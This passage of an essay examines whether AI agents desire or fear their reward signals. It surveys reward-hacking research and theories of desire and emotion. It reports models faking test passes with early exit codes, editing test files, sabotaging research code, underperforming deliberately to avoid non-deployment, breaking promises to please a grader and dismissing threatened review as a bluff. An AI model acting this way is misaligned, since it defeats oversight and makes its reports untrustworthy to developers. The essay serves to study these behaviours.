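By the definition used here, the Selfgrade models wireheaded, since they forced their own reward signal to a high value. But they didn't need to know that the grade was their reward. The researchers trained them with REINFORCE, subtracting a running average of past rewards from each new reward. Suppose a model gives itself 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, whatever it writes. The average is 0.75, so the updates make a grade of 1 more likely and a grade of 0.5 less likely, until the model nearly always gives itself 1. This can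 happen without the model predicting its reward or comparing two states of the channel, so the experiment shows a tendency of the learning algorithm but doesn't establish what the policy prefers.

### Cheating in real training tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, late 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that was closer to ordinary training. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the test program early with an exit code that signals success, so that the grader recorded a pass for tests that had not finished. This is input tampering, because it falsifies the information that the reward function receives.

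After training on cheating, the model began to misbehave in ways that had brought it no reward in training. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage research code. Training on cheating can therefore lead to other kinds of misbehaviour, but sabotage is not evidence that a model values its reward signal.

A remedy that is more informative about motive was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. So two models can tamper in the same way for the same reward and still come out of training with different dispositions.

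### Thinking about the grader

A model can also learn to think about its grader without tampering with it or gaming it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They studied part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This part aimed only to make the model more capable and came before any safety training.

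Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in a test where the model had a reason to falsify safety logs, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also wrote more about "reward" and searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there.

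In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high, so thinking about the grader did not reliably make the model behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study and found no misaligned behaviour in those. The model very rarely cheated successfully in this stretch of training, which may be why the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

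Safety training had uneven effects. Between the end of this stage and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases and falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. But in a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions, such as answering badly on purpose, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. The drop in metagaming in the log test may mean that the model stopped thinking about the grader, or only that it stopped writing about it.

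The essay *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test on the same models. The model is told to give one kind of number, but a hint that looks like grading information indicates that another kind will score. The model from late in the capabilities training followed the hint more often than either an earlier version or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, and it decoded the hint step by step in its reasoning.

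The late model still sometimes followed the hint when the instructions said that doing so would be misaligned, and when they said that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff. This shows that, at least in this task, the model strongly favours whatever it thinks will score. This isn't tampering, because the model only used what the grader appeared to reveal and didn't alter the grader itself.

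Searching for a grader can be a first step towards tampering or a way to work out what the task requires. The same ambiguity arose in a real security incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents involved seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards looks the same as one that does what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and the developers each preferred. The documents never showed an AI acting on these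 preferences, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

Earlier attempts that described only one party's preference had failed. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts to use it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party and trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader wants feature f and the developers want its opposite. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

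(rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the developers want f)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. This resembles the test of varying only the channel, except that the researchers vary the model's beliefs about the channel rather than the channel itself.

Højmark and colleagues used three matters of programming style that nobody has much reason to care about, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. To check the method, they first trained models to please a known party. A model trained to please the grader shifted by 81 percentage points towards the grader when its documents described the grader and users as having opposing preferences. The method worked less well for a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the training of that model, which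 had favoured the grader beforehand.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as training progressed. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

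Another experiment used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then found it couldn't finish a coding task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
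|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues usually report such differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can't get much closer to it. On that scale the difference grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. They found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

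The late model broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so that belief explains little of the 87 per cent. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model mostly honest. It is worrying that its honesty depended so heavily on what it thought would score well.

The last experiment compared ordinary models with ones that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests by editing the test files. This fits the definition of reward-function tampering because the test files determined the reward, though some writers would call it specification gaming. After this training, the average shift towards the grader on one feature of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The gpt-oss-120b result suggests that the model had learned something broader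 than how to edit test files, since the documents never mentioned doing so.

The evidence for the trend in o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The researchers had to adjust the documents repeatedly to get reliable results, so a finding of no effect in a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work.

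### What did the model mean by "reward"?

Even written reasoning, which looks like more direct evidence of a model's motives, can be read in the four ways Turner distinguished: as loose language, as imitation of what the model has read about AIs, as a sign of an instrumental interest in reward, or as a sign of a final preference for it.

The experiment with implanted beliefs is evidence that the late version of o3 was not just using "reward" loosely. If the word only meant doing what the user or developer asked, the model should not have sided so strongly with a grader that had different criteria. The experiment is less helpful for distinguishing the remaining readings, because a model would follow the grader whether it was imitating stories about reward-hungry machines, wanted a good score to avoid modification, or simply wanted the score. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use "reward-seeking"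 for both instrumental and final preferences.

Commenters on the toy environment disagreed about whether the late o3 model wanted reward for its own sake or for something else it might bring. One argued that it must be close to wanting reward for its own sake, because a model with long-term plans wouldn't reveal its misalignment by following such an obvious hint. Another replied that the model had little reason to hide, since it hadn't yet had any training that penalised looking misaligned, and that a model that first sought reward to gain power might have acquired a habit of pursuing it without rehearsing the reason each time. This commenter concluded that nobody could currently tell which kind of model this was. That seems right, since the hint test offered the same score in either case.

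The words a model uses in its reasoning can also change meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the scenario described in the task. It also used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. The researchers could not tell from the reasoning before a misaligned action why the model had taken it.

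Models sometimes think about graders without saying so in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, with apparently "only modest behavioral effects". According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during training and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that such awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helped the model score well, but a model could use information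 about its grader for any of Turner's four reasons.

### Turner's test

Turner has said what evidence would prove his prediction wrong. It would be a published, credible result on a trained system that meets three conditions:

1. When it has a clear choice, the system chooses a higher reward signal without the task over the completed task without the signal, in more than 70 per cent of cases and across varied tasks.
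2. The behaviour emerges from standard reinforcement learning. The developers haven't told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

None of the experiments described here meets all three conditions:

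| Experiment | What the researchers observed | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Tampering in about 0.14% of trials | Far too rare, after training designed to teach cheating |
| Africa and Ting | Inflated self-grades | The grade was the reward by design, and the models could do the task as well |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Cheating, including false test results, and wider misbehaviour | No choice between the signal and the task |
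| Schoen and Nitishinskaya | Reasoning about reward and searches for a grader | No such choice, and mostly no tampering |
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Siding with the grader over developers | The models did not try to influence the signal |
| Højmark and colleagues, models trained to cheat | Edited test files and greater sensitivity to the grader | No test of the signal against the task |

The 87 per cent figure for broken promises is above Turner's threshold, but it measures a different choice. The model broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it expected to get both the finished task and the reward.

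Turner also sets a stricter test for whether reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour. It requires the first result plus evidence against imitation. For example, researchers could repeat the result in a model that had never read about AI, or show that it persists after the removal of stereotypes about badly behaved machines.

A model can fail both tests and still have a preference about its reward channel. The tests detect only a preference strong enough to outweigh the task, so they would miss the mild interest in reward that Turner and Byrnes both consider possible.

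Either test would be hard to run on a capable model, because a plain offer in the prompt might look like a trap. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users over a stated grader because it thought the real graders would reward that choice. A reward-seeker could decline a forced signal for the same reason. The opposite error is also possible, since the late o3 model often reasoned that its developers wanted to see it being cunning, and a model that believed this might seize the signal to please them.

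Training a model to hold certain beliefs about the channel, instead of stating them in the prompt, might avoid some of these problems. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that a certain file sets its recorded reward and another copy that the file does nothing, then compare how often each copy edits the file. Højmark and colleagues think their technique could measure other dispositions in this way, but they are unsure that it will keep working, because a more capable model might notice the change to its beliefs.

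## Are these preferences desires?

An ideal planner ranks futures because its designers gave it a formula to rank them. Whether it also wants what it ranks highest depends on which effects of desire a theory treats as essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea and will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and judge it a good idea. The office robot may show only some of these effects, since it may work hard for a high reward signal without enjoying anything.

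### Prediction and the intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains desire in terms of prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. We can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires.

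If a thing has desires whenever its behaviour can be explained by them, too many things seem to qualify. A lectern could count as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't help us predict its behaviour. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose a desire that fit.

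The theory also seems to make desires depend on the observer. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and so didn't need to mention desires. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

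The stance works well for an ideal reward maximiser. In the ten-step example, anyone who assumes that the robot wants a high total signal can predict that it will try to force the signal once its chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. They can do this without reading its code or knowing which method it will use, so on Dennett's account the robot wants the signal.

Some current-reward-function agents are easier to interpret as having desires than others. In the world of rocks and diamonds, the TI-considering agent avoids the user because it wants rocks and believes that a correction would make it deliver diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent is harder to interpret because it plans as though it will keep collecting rocks, even if it knows that the user will correct it. We could say that it has a false belief about its own future, or that it doesn't care what it will want later. Dennett holds that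 when behaviour is not fully rational and competing interpretations predict it equally well, there may be no fact about which is right.

For trained policies, the most useful evidence comes from the experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues. The late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, but rarely when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. We would expect this difference if the model wants a good grade, but not if it wants to keep its promises. This supports attributing a desire for good grades to the model, at least in tasks of this kind.

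Dennett adds that a simple system's desires have very little content. A thermostat that heats a room could also control the water level in a tank, and it has no concept of heat, so saying "it wants the room warmer" credits it with too much. The content becomes more specific as a system gains more ways to perceive and act on its surroundings, because this makes it harder to use for anything else. The robot whose single weight θ decides between mop and cloth is much like the thermostat. A model that searches for a grader, decodes hints about scoring and changes its answers to match has many more connections to its grader, so its desire is more plausibly about being graded.

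### How behaviour would change

According to the encyclopedia, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into a causal test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

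Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Because of ice, it moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the cheese is usually on the left and the mouse has learned this. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse changes direction. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually moves the wrong way.

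The test can separate final from instrumental desires. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means. It would still adapt to where the cheese is even if getting the cheese had no further effects, so it wants the cheese for its own sake.

Engineers could test the office robot in the same way, provided it knew about each change. A reward maximiser would adapt to changes in how its actions affect the cable. If a spare cable guaranteed the same signal, it would stop adapting, because it wants a working cable only as a means to the signal. It would adapt to changes in how the signal is set even if the signal affected nothing else, so it wants the signal for its own sake. A TI-considering agent would adapt to changes in how its later reward function affects its later actions, but a TI-ignoring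 agent would not, so the TI-ignoring agent has no desire about its later reward function, even as a means.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone does not qualify, because it would carry on as before if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. By the same reasoning, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the frozen policy.

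"In general" allows exceptions. The network that had learned to switch levers kept adapting to lever swaps even after its weights were fixed. The late version of o3 changed its answers to fit a hint about what would score. Both responded to new information about the results of their actions, so both seem to pass the test within a narrow range of tasks.

The test can also give different results for a system and its parts. In a common design called actor-critic, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor chooses actions the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues analyse the actor as wanting only a high rating from the critic, and the critic as wanting only accurate predictions. Suppose the critic predicts 6 for working and 10 for covering the camera lens, so the actor covers the lens. If covering it stops bringing reward, the actor will keep doing it until the critic revises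 its prediction. Neither part wants reward, but together they adapt to get more of it. An analysis that treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly imply that the system was not trying to influence its reward.

Action-based theories of desire have trouble with desires for outcomes that no action can affect. The encyclopedia's examples include wanting a committee to decide in your favour regardless of what you do. The robot whose reward program runs in a building it can never reach or contact is in a similar position. It ranks a rigged program above an honest one, but this ranking never affects its behaviour. A defender of such a theory can say that the robot has only a wish, or that it would be disposed to act if it came to believe it could.

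### What counts as an agent?

These theories ascribe desires to things that act, so it matters which machines act. Machine learning researchers call reinforcement learning systems "agents", and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has defended this usage. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares these systems with those trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples of correct outputs. Both kinds learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria, but Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because it is sensitive to what an output is useful for.

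Butlin's criterion depends on how a system was trained, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether it would still adapt. A frozen policy could therefore count as an agent under Butlin's criterion but not under theirs. Large language models are harder to classify because developers first train them to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning.

Butlin (2023) also distinguishes degrees of agency. Reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and those that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar standard for agency itself, arguing that its essential property is the ability to model the outcomes of different actions. An ideal planner meets this higher standard, while a simple learner that only updates a reward estimate for each action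 can adapt its behaviour to changes in its environment but does not meet the standard.

### The reward theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder, later working with Nomy Arpaly, looked for whatever in the brain causes the effects we associate with desire and concluded that it is the reward system, which uses dopamine. In the encyclopedia's summary of their theory, an organism desires something when its representations of that thing drive its reward-based learning. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as a perception of food.

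According to Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the reward system continually computes how much reward the organism is receiving and how much it expected to receive. The difference is a learning signal, which is positive when things go better than expected. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan is learning to dance. He steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal. According to the theory, Juan wants the smile, or more likely the approval it expresses, rather than the learning signal.

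The same reasoning applies to a robot that learns from a reward function. According to a review of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, something counts as a reward if representing it tends to contribute to the reward signal. If the reward program detects messes in a camera picture, a clean floor is the reward, and the number the program outputs is only part of the learning mechanism. Schroeder's theory therefore supports the view that training on reward doesn't by itself make an agent want the reward signal. Turner reaches a similar view, but he bases his prediction on what the policy comes to pursue, while Schroeder looks at what drives the learning.

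The behavioural test of Ward and colleagues and the reward theory can give different results. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was, so by the behavioural test it didn't intend to get the coin. But under the reward theory it seems to have wanted the coin throughout training, because the coin triggered the reward.

The theory is harder to apply to machines than to brains. A brain's reward system responds to the organism's own perceptions and thoughts. A language model's reward may come from a human rater or a separate test program, so the representation that determines the reward may lie outside the network. In that case, if anything has the desire, it is a larger system that includes the rater or program.

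Under this theory, an agent must also be capable of reward-based learning to have desires. An ideal planner computes the best action from its model and need not learn by reinforcement. If it doesn't, it has no desires under the theory, even if it seizes its reward channel. The same is true of a current-reward-function agent that only plans. A trained policy loses its desires when developers permanently switch off its learning, because its representations can no longer produce a learning signal.

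### When the signal is itself represented

By the reward theory, a learner can represent its reward signal without wanting it, though the claim that it wants what triggers the signal, and not the signal, seems less secure in that case. Suppose the office robot's world model includes its cable and the number the cable carries. Its reward program still calculates reward only from the state of the floor. The representation of the signal doesn't drive any learning, so by the theory the robot still doesn't want the signal.

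Now suppose the designers display the robot's last reward on a screen, point the reward program's camera at the screen, and add a bonus whenever the displayed number is high. A representation of the signal then helps to drive the learning. By the same theory, the robot wants a high number on the screen, and if the screen is accurate, the robot also wants a high signal, at least as a means to that number. The claim therefore holds for reward functions that respond only to things other than the signal, and designers can make it false.

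The screen could also misrepresent how much reward there is, so a robot that wanted the number on the screen to be high might be satisfied with a false display. Pober explains that on Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the brain's record of received reward cannot be wrong in this way, because the record constitutes the reward.

Overwriting the stored reward differs because the learning signal arrives without any representation of a clean floor. The closest human parallel is addiction, in which a drug stimulates the reward system artificially. Arpaly and Schroeder deny that addicts want the drug as strongly as their behaviour suggests. They argue that addicts act partly from habit, and that their brains predict more reward than the drug delivers, which causes cravings out of proportion to the desire. A review of their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions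 both explanations. It argues that awareness is the best way to stop a tic but doesn't weaken an addiction, so addiction seems to be more than habit. It also suggests that cravings may simply be how strong desires feel when unsatisfied.

Pober would tie desires to expected reward instead of received reward. He imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory implies that she wanted them all along, or at least something they provide. It is more natural to say that she formed the desire when she tasted them. His main argument is that a desire has to motivate action before its object arrives, and received reward comes too late to do so. In a well-known experiment, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light blinked. At first their learning signal came with the juice, but after training it came with the light.

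The revised theory gives a plausible account of tampering. Like Marge before the dinner, a robot that has never overwritten its reward, and whose estimates don't indicate that doing so would increase it, has no desire to tamper, however much reward tampering would bring. If it tampers by accident, its reward estimates rise and it begins to want to tamper again. Byrnes describes much the same process when he calls a planner's value function its desires.

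Arpaly and Schroeder object that an expectation of reward is not a desire, because it is a prediction that can be true or false, and a desire cannot be either. Pober thinks this objection relies on a mistaken conception of desire. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, Byrnes's planner acts on beliefs about reward, and the states he calls its desires do not count as desires.

### Where the accounts disagree

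The accounts give these answers for an ideal planner that doesn't learn by reinforcement and for a policy whose training has ended:

| Account | Ideal reward maximiser | Current-reward-function agent | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Wants a high signal | Wants what its present function rewards | Wants whatever best predicts its behaviour |
| Causal test | Wants a high signal for its own sake | Wants what its present function rewards | Wants nothing, unless it adapts to new information |
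| Reward theory | Wants nothing | Wants nothing | Wants nothing |

The accounts differ less about a robot that is still learning. If its reward function responds accurately to clean floors, and it changes its methods when they stop working, it can count as wanting clean floors under every account, even if it feels nothing.

The intentional stance, the causal test and the reward theory disagree most about the ideal reward maximiser. It is the clearest example of an agent that wants reward according to the first two, but it has no desires at all according to the third. This is a serious problem for the reward theory, because such a planner could scheme for years to protect its reward signal. According to the encyclopedia, the theory also has the opposite problem, since it would allow a creature unable to move or feel to have desires as long as it represented things and learned in the right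 way. One compromise, from the review of *In Praise of Desire*, is that some desires may come from reward-based learning and others from judgements about what would be best. A planner might then have desires of the second kind, but only if its ranking counted as a judgement.

### Does desire require consciousness or life?

All three accounts face the objection that they leave out feeling. Pober cites Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, so it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. It may be just as wrong to say that a policy wants to press a button because it does so whenever it sees one.

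Galen Strawson argues that desire requires consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to it. He finds it conceivable that a creature unable to act could still have desires, because some things would please it. On this view, an unconscious reward maximiser ranks outcomes but has no desires. It would still guard its reward cable, because the formula it uses to choose actions doesn't include feelings.

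One reply is that people keep their desires while they sleep. Even when awake, Ben may want new skates for months but rarely think about them. Strawson can answer that a sleeping person is still disposed to feel pleasure, whereas an unconscious machine never is. Schroeder and two colleagues reply instead that consciousness presents things as they are, whereas desires concern how things should be, so desires cannot be elements of consciousness. *Pleasure and Desire* takes an intermediate position. It explains desire in terms of pleasure but allows that pleasure can be unconscious, so a machine might meet its condition for desire without being conscious.

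A reward signal is not automatically pleasure. Carolyn Morillo identified pleasure with dopamine release in the brain's reward system, but rats deprived of that system still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on it. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. He starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, and asks what features a state needs to do this, apart from consciousness. A number that adjusts weights may lack those features even if it is called a reward.

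A further objection is that only a living thing can want anything. An organism must keep feeding and repairing itself or it will die, so events are good or bad for it whatever anyone else intends. A robot can go without power for a year and then resume working, and its designers chose its goals. Ring and Orseau's survival agent tries to keep its code intact, but only because they gave it a utility function that values this.

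Some philosophers hold a related view, that a desire is a state whose biological function is to bring about its own satisfaction. This would exclude machines if only natural selection could supply the function, but defenders of machine desires can argue that training supplies functions too, since it also keeps some internal states and discards others because of their effects. Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, apple trees and chess computers alike, and judges it by how much it helps to predict each of them, so he doesn't treat life as a dividing line.

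## Can such an agent fear for its reward?

An agent can fear that its reward channel will fail if it prefers that the channel not fail and doesn't know whether it will. An ideal reward maximiser can easily meet both conditions. Neither its formula nor its behaviour settles the separate question of whether it can be frightened.

### Fearing that something will happen, and being afraid

The online essay *fear or fear* points out that "I'm concerned that X" can mean that the speaker feels fear about X, or only that X would be bad and might be true. In *A Causal Theory of Experiential Fear*, the philosopher Wayne Davis (1988) similarly distinguishes propositional fear, the attitude of being afraid that something is so, from experiential fear, the state of being afraid. Either can occur without the other. For example, Kathy may be afraid that it will rain without being in a state of fear.

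He defines the state in terms of the attitude. Someone experiences fear when a propositional fear of harm is active in their mind and directly causes involuntary arousal and unhappiness. The more arousal it causes, the greater the fear. The propositional fear must also persist, so someone who keeps trembling after learning that the danger has passed is no longer experiencing fear.

Propositional fear can guide action without any of this. Following the philosopher Robert Gordon, Davis distinguishes acting out of fear from being motivated by fear. A driver who calmly brakes because he is afraid he might crash at his present speed is motivated by fear but isn't acting out of it. Davis also cites experiments on dogs whose sympathetic nerves, which produce much of the body's arousal, no longer worked. The dogs still learned to avoid a threat, though more slowly than normal. If the office robot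 encloses its reward cable in a steel duct, it may likewise be motivated by fear without acting out of it.

### Which agents meet the two conditions?

The two conditions for propositional fear appear in the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory of emotion. As Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016) summarise the theory in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fear arises when someone thinks an undesired event is possible but not certain, and the fear's intensity is the event's probability multiplied by how undesirable it is.

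When an ideal planner ranks an event lower, that can stand in for wishing it not to happen, at least on theories that allow planners to have desires. The table applies when the planner is uncertain whether each event will occur, rewards are positive, and a missing signal counts as 0.

| Agent | Can it fear a cut channel? | Can it fear an altered reward function? | Can it fear correction by its user? |
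|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Yes | Yes, if the new function would give less reward | Yes, if the correction closes a loophole |
| TI-considering agent | Only if the cut would change its later behaviour | Yes, if it would later act worse by its present function | Yes, on the same condition |
| TI-ignoring agent | No | No | No |
| Direct learner | Yes, if it would lose useful evidence | Yes, if its evidence would become less informative | Not if it trusts the user |
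| Planner with no channel in its model | No | No | No |

The TI-ignoring agent can't fear a change to its reward function, even if it expects one, because it plans as if the change would make no difference. The planner with no reward channel in its model can't fear a cut cable, because it can neither rank that outcome nor give it a probability. A simple learning algorithm can't fear one for the same reason.

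The uncertainty condition also rules out fear in some agents that care a great deal about their channel. A reward maximiser that is certain its cable will be cut at noon can't fear that this will happen, although it may fear that the repair will fail. One that is certain its cable is safe can't fear for it.

The closest evidence for trained policies comes from the experiments on o3's beliefs about its grader. They suggest that the model prefers to score well, but not that it ever considered whether somebody might cut or alter the channel that delivers its score.

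### Fear as an anticipated loss of value

Moerland and colleagues turned the belief-desire theory into a formula for agents that plan with a model of the world. They start from the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the agent assigns to its present state, r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state it reaches. They treat a positive error as joy and a negative one as distress. Fear is then distress that the agent anticipates. From its present state s₀, the agent imagines many possible futures and calculates

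F(s₀) = the minimum over s′ of P(s′) × (discounted rewards on the way + γᵈV(s′) − V(s₀))

where P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ and d is the number of steps it takes. If no product is negative, fear is zero. Hope is the largest positive product. Because the calculation picks out a particular future state, the agent can also report what it fears.

Suppose that on the office robot's next step, which earns nothing, a visitor may trip over the reward cable and break it with probability p. If the cable survives, the robot will earn 0.5 on every later step, which is worth 5 with γ at 0.9. If the cable breaks, it will earn nothing more. The robot's present value is 0.9 × 5 × (1 − p), or 4.5(1 − p), and a broken cable would take all of it away. The formula therefore gives

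F = −4.5p(1 − p)

With a 10 per cent risk, the fear is −0.405. It is strongest at 50 per cent, where it reaches −1.125, and disappears when p is 0 or 1. If the break is certain, the robot's value is already zero, so the break would not lower it. The formula includes the uncertainty condition, but it also implies that a 90 per cent risk causes no more fear than a 10 per cent risk. This seems wrong for people, who don't usually become less afraid as a disaster becomes more likely.

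*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) also treats fear as anticipated distress. According to this theory, fear lasts only while the agent faces uncertainty or is still learning.

### What the simulations showed

Moerland and colleagues tested their formulas in three small tasks. In the first, a taxi had to deliver a passenger, and 30 per cent of attempted drop-offs failed. The agent first succeeded after about 400 steps but showed no hope on its next approaches to the destination. It had never seen a drop-off fail, so it treated success as certain. Hope appeared only after the first failure, around step 500.

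In the second task, agents walked along a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for falling and 0.001 for each ordinary step. An agent that imagined 100 futures, each four steps long, detected the danger from up to four squares away. An agent that looked only two steps ahead, or imagined only 15 futures, sometimes missed it from three or four squares away.

Fear also depended on how the agent chose its actions. One agent occasionally acted at random, so its fear rose sharply beside the cliff, where it might walk off. Another also varied its actions but rarely chose very bad ones. It was more afraid farther from the cliff, because it might step onto a slippery path by the edge. An agent of the first kind could also fear pulling out its own reward cable by mistake.

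In the third task, a version of Pacman, the agent could see that a ghost was in a corridor but not how far away it was. Its fear of a ghost below was greatest near the bottom of the corridor, where the ghost had to be close. When it saw no ghost, its hope was greatest just before corners. Its hope was low right beside the pellet it was trying to reach, because it was almost certain to get the pellet.

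The word "felt" in that last sentence goes beyond the evidence. The programs calculated a number called fear but didn't use it to influence the agents' actions, which Moerland and colleagues left for future work. An engineer could calculate the same number for any planner that assigns values and probabilities to future states. The formula doesn't include arousal or unhappiness, so at most it measures propositional fear.

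The number also depends on how the designers scale the penalties. In early versions, an agent some distance from the cliff feared taking a step back more than falling, because the step back was much more likely and the penalty for falling was too small. None of the agents had a model of its reward channel. If one did, the formula would apply to a broken cable as it does to a cliff.

*Modeling the Experience of Emotion* (2009) discusses a different approach, a system of formal logic in which an agent fears that a plan will fail if it hopes the plan will achieve a goal and believes that it might not. Fear then always comes with hope, and an agent with no plan for reaching a goal can neither hope for it nor fear failure. This seems too strict, since people fear earthquakes they can't prevent. Similarly, the robot whose reward program runs in a building it can never reach can't plan to protect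 the program, but it can prefer that the program keep running and be unsure whether it will.

### Why negative rewards need not mean dread

An earlier, simpler model in Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker's *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015) treated a positive state value as hope and a negative one as fear. This makes an agent's emotions depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

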